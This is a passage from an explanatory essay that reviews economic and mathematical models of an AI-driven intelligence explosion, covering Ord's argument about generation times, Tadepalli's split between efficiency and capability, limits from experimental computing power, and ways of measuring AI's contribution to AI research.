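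Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth would last. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 forecast implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely, though a process can grow a great deal before it levels off. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad criticises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if growth stopped just before the last month, the machines would be far more intelligent than when they started.

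He thinks such claims require extraordinary evidence, because they imply machines that exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed mice. A shorter acceleration would need less evidence. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to criticism from philosophers, considers the most extreme forms of takeoff highly improbable but finds it credible that AI's work on AI could quickly change the abilities of language models in ways that matter for safety.

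### The length of each round

The effect of feedback also depends on how long each round takes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared after a delay, because they came from fission products that took time to break down. The reaction would have died away without these late neutrons, so its growth had to wait for them, and the output took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

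Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that earlier models neglect it. These models treat feedback as continuous, as though every improvement immediately sped up the research. In practice, researchers must develop a method, train a system with it and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next round.

If each round of improvement brings a finite gain, ability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. The rounds must therefore shorten quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit into one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

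Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, ability remains finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a huge and rapidly growing factor. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, taking 1/*n*^1.01 years, adding a small and diminishing amount in each round is enough for ability to reach infinity in finite time. Ord calls such growth "singular".

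Growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting value. Its growth rate keeps rising, but the measure never becomes infinite. In the standard models with a fixed exponent, all growth faster than exponential is singular, so a forecaster using them might wrongly infer a singularity from a few months of accelerating growth.

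A continuous model can produce the same kind of growth. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another, the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A). Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord considers this a narrow possibility in continuous models because a little duplication of work could easily remove the effect. In models with a minimum generation time, this general kind of growth is the default for accelerating progress.

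He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a new way to make chips may take decades, and a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can take only seconds to redesign a scaffold, the ordinary software that connects it to tools and organises its work. But a scaffold is only a small part of the system, so the gains from redesigning it would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

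Ord therefore considers the following sequence plausible.

1. Human researchers drive roughly exponential progress.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. The remaining improvements run out, and ability levels off.

His argument is strong evidence against literal infinities, which few people expected. It is much weaker evidence about how fast progress could become. As Ord points out, if AI only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of its path, the world would still see a decade of progress every year.

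### Ceilings and choices of measure

Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Our solar system has the energy of only one star. Silicon chips may reach their best possible design long before computers reach the limits of physics, and neural networks may be far from the best way to use a chip. Training data may also lack some information, especially practical knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

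A machine could therefore stop improving well short of an ideal mind. Ord doesn't estimate how far above human ability any of these limits lies, and their existence doesn't mean they are close to human level.

The choice of measure also affects what an explosion would mean. Many recent models take A to be computational efficiency, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. When *r* is above 1, these models predict that the same chips will do ever more work, but each AI researcher may be no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence. But even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods succeed at every task. Much recent training depends on automatically checking whether answers are correct, which is hard to do for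 many kinds of judgment.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 averages 1,000. For a system that never fails, the figure is infinite, although its success rate is only slightly higher, at 100 percent. METR's time horizon can also become infinite. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

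### Better machines and more copies

Measuring progress by efficiency alone also assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky doubted whether quantity could replace quality. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

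Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He asks under what conditions progress in both would keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, research output cannot exceed

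1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. The number σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises output at most about 6 times, and automating 90 percent raises it at most about 370 times.

Greater capability alone is not enough for an explosion either. If a company has 100 human researchers, and its chips can do as much work as 50 more, the total can never exceed the work of 150 people. Teaching the AI new tasks spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding any. An explosion requires efficiency gains that increase the supply of AI labour and capability gains that let that labour do more tasks.

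Each condition has its own returns to research, and both must be above 1.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95 percent range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli estimates that better algorithms let the same computing power do about 2.5 times as much work each year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles slightly more often than research effort. This efficiency estimate is very close to the threshold, and a fall of about 6 percent in the returns would prevent an explosion in his model.

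The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. With his central values, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

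This last step requires strong assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. But choosing a research question may take an experienced scientist only an hour, and a system that can complete week-long software tasks may still choose badly. METR's tasks may also be a poor sample of AI research. The median capability estimate in his simulations is 2.01, but the range extends below 1.

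Efficiency is the greater source of uncertainty. Tadepalli combines four estimates of its growth, which differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, and the lowest about 0.1. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. He warns that 49 percent is therefore only the share of simulations that produced an explosion under the ranges he chose, not the probability of one.

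The model also leaves out some routes to faster progress. It counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at tasks people can already do, so within a single task it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It assumes that people always do some tasks, so it is unsuitable for a world in which AI does all the research.

### Computing power for experiments

The most important omission is the computing power that companies need, beyond running AI researchers, to train new models and test ideas. Tadepalli excludes both training and experiments, and names experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Shah and colleagues similarly say that the simpler models overestimate growth by treating thinking as the only input to research.

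A calculation with invented shares shows how much this could matter. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to progress:

research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Suppose also that computing power for experiments has grown fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the largest training runs. The combined research input has then grown about threefold a year, faster than staff alone, so the same progress implies lower returns, and Tadepalli's efficiency figure falls from 1.07 to about 0.8. If the number of chips stayed fixed during an explosion, only labour would increase, and doubling it would raise research output by 41 percent. This would halve the effective returns to about 0.4, well below the threshold.

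Better software could undo the second reduction by cutting the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. If the computing power needed for experiments fell as fast as that needed for AI labour, the returns would go back up to 0.8, or to slightly above 1 with the highest of Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency growth. A company with better taste in choosing experiments could also make better use of its computing power.

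These savings might not be available when they are needed most. According to one of Tadepalli's sources, training efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training multiplied efficiency by about 2,700, and all other changes multiplied it by only about 2.6. If future improvements also work best at larger scales, researchers with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them and might be unable to test them properly.

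Researchers disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments. Estimates cited by Tadepalli range from no substitution, where extra researchers are useless once every chip is busy, to fairly easy substitution, where enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. The need for experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion in the first case and only slow it down in the second.

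However, the number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Global human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI becomes able to replace human researchers, growth in hardware alone could therefore greatly accelerate research, even with *r* below 1. That acceleration would last only as long as companies could keep adding chips, whereas a software explosion would not require more chips.

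### Measurements of AI-driven acceleration

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days after 2023. How much AI contributed to this speedup is unclear, because companies were also hiring rapidly and buying more chips. To detect self-sustaining feedback, researchers would have to find progress speeding up by more than the added staff and chips can explain.

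Tadepalli tries to infer the strength of feedback from past growth, which requires a detailed model of research tasks. He contrasts this with *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which focuses on measuring how strongly research output responds to changes in its inputs. Their approach needs fewer assumptions about how the work divides into tasks but makes less use of historical data.

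AI companies have better data than outsiders, but they measure different things. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI has sped up their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. To produce the figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, used its own models to rate them, and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Tadepalli could not use the results in his model because Anthropic published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

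Research speed does not rise in proportion to the share of work that is automated. If AI fully automated 26 percent of research tasks, research output could increase at most about 2.2 times under Tadepalli's central values, even with unlimited computing power. The actual increase would be smaller, because computing power is limited and people still supervise the work. But the automated share rose quickly, and in his model the limit rises faster as the remaining human share shrinks.

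Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The reports would show whether AI is shortening the rounds of improvement as well as increasing the gain from each. They could not prove that an explosion had begun. Returns above 1 over a few months are evidence for continued acceleration, but returns can fall as easy improvements run out, and rounds can get only so short. The estimates are also so uncertain and so close to the threshold that small measurement errors could reverse the forecast.
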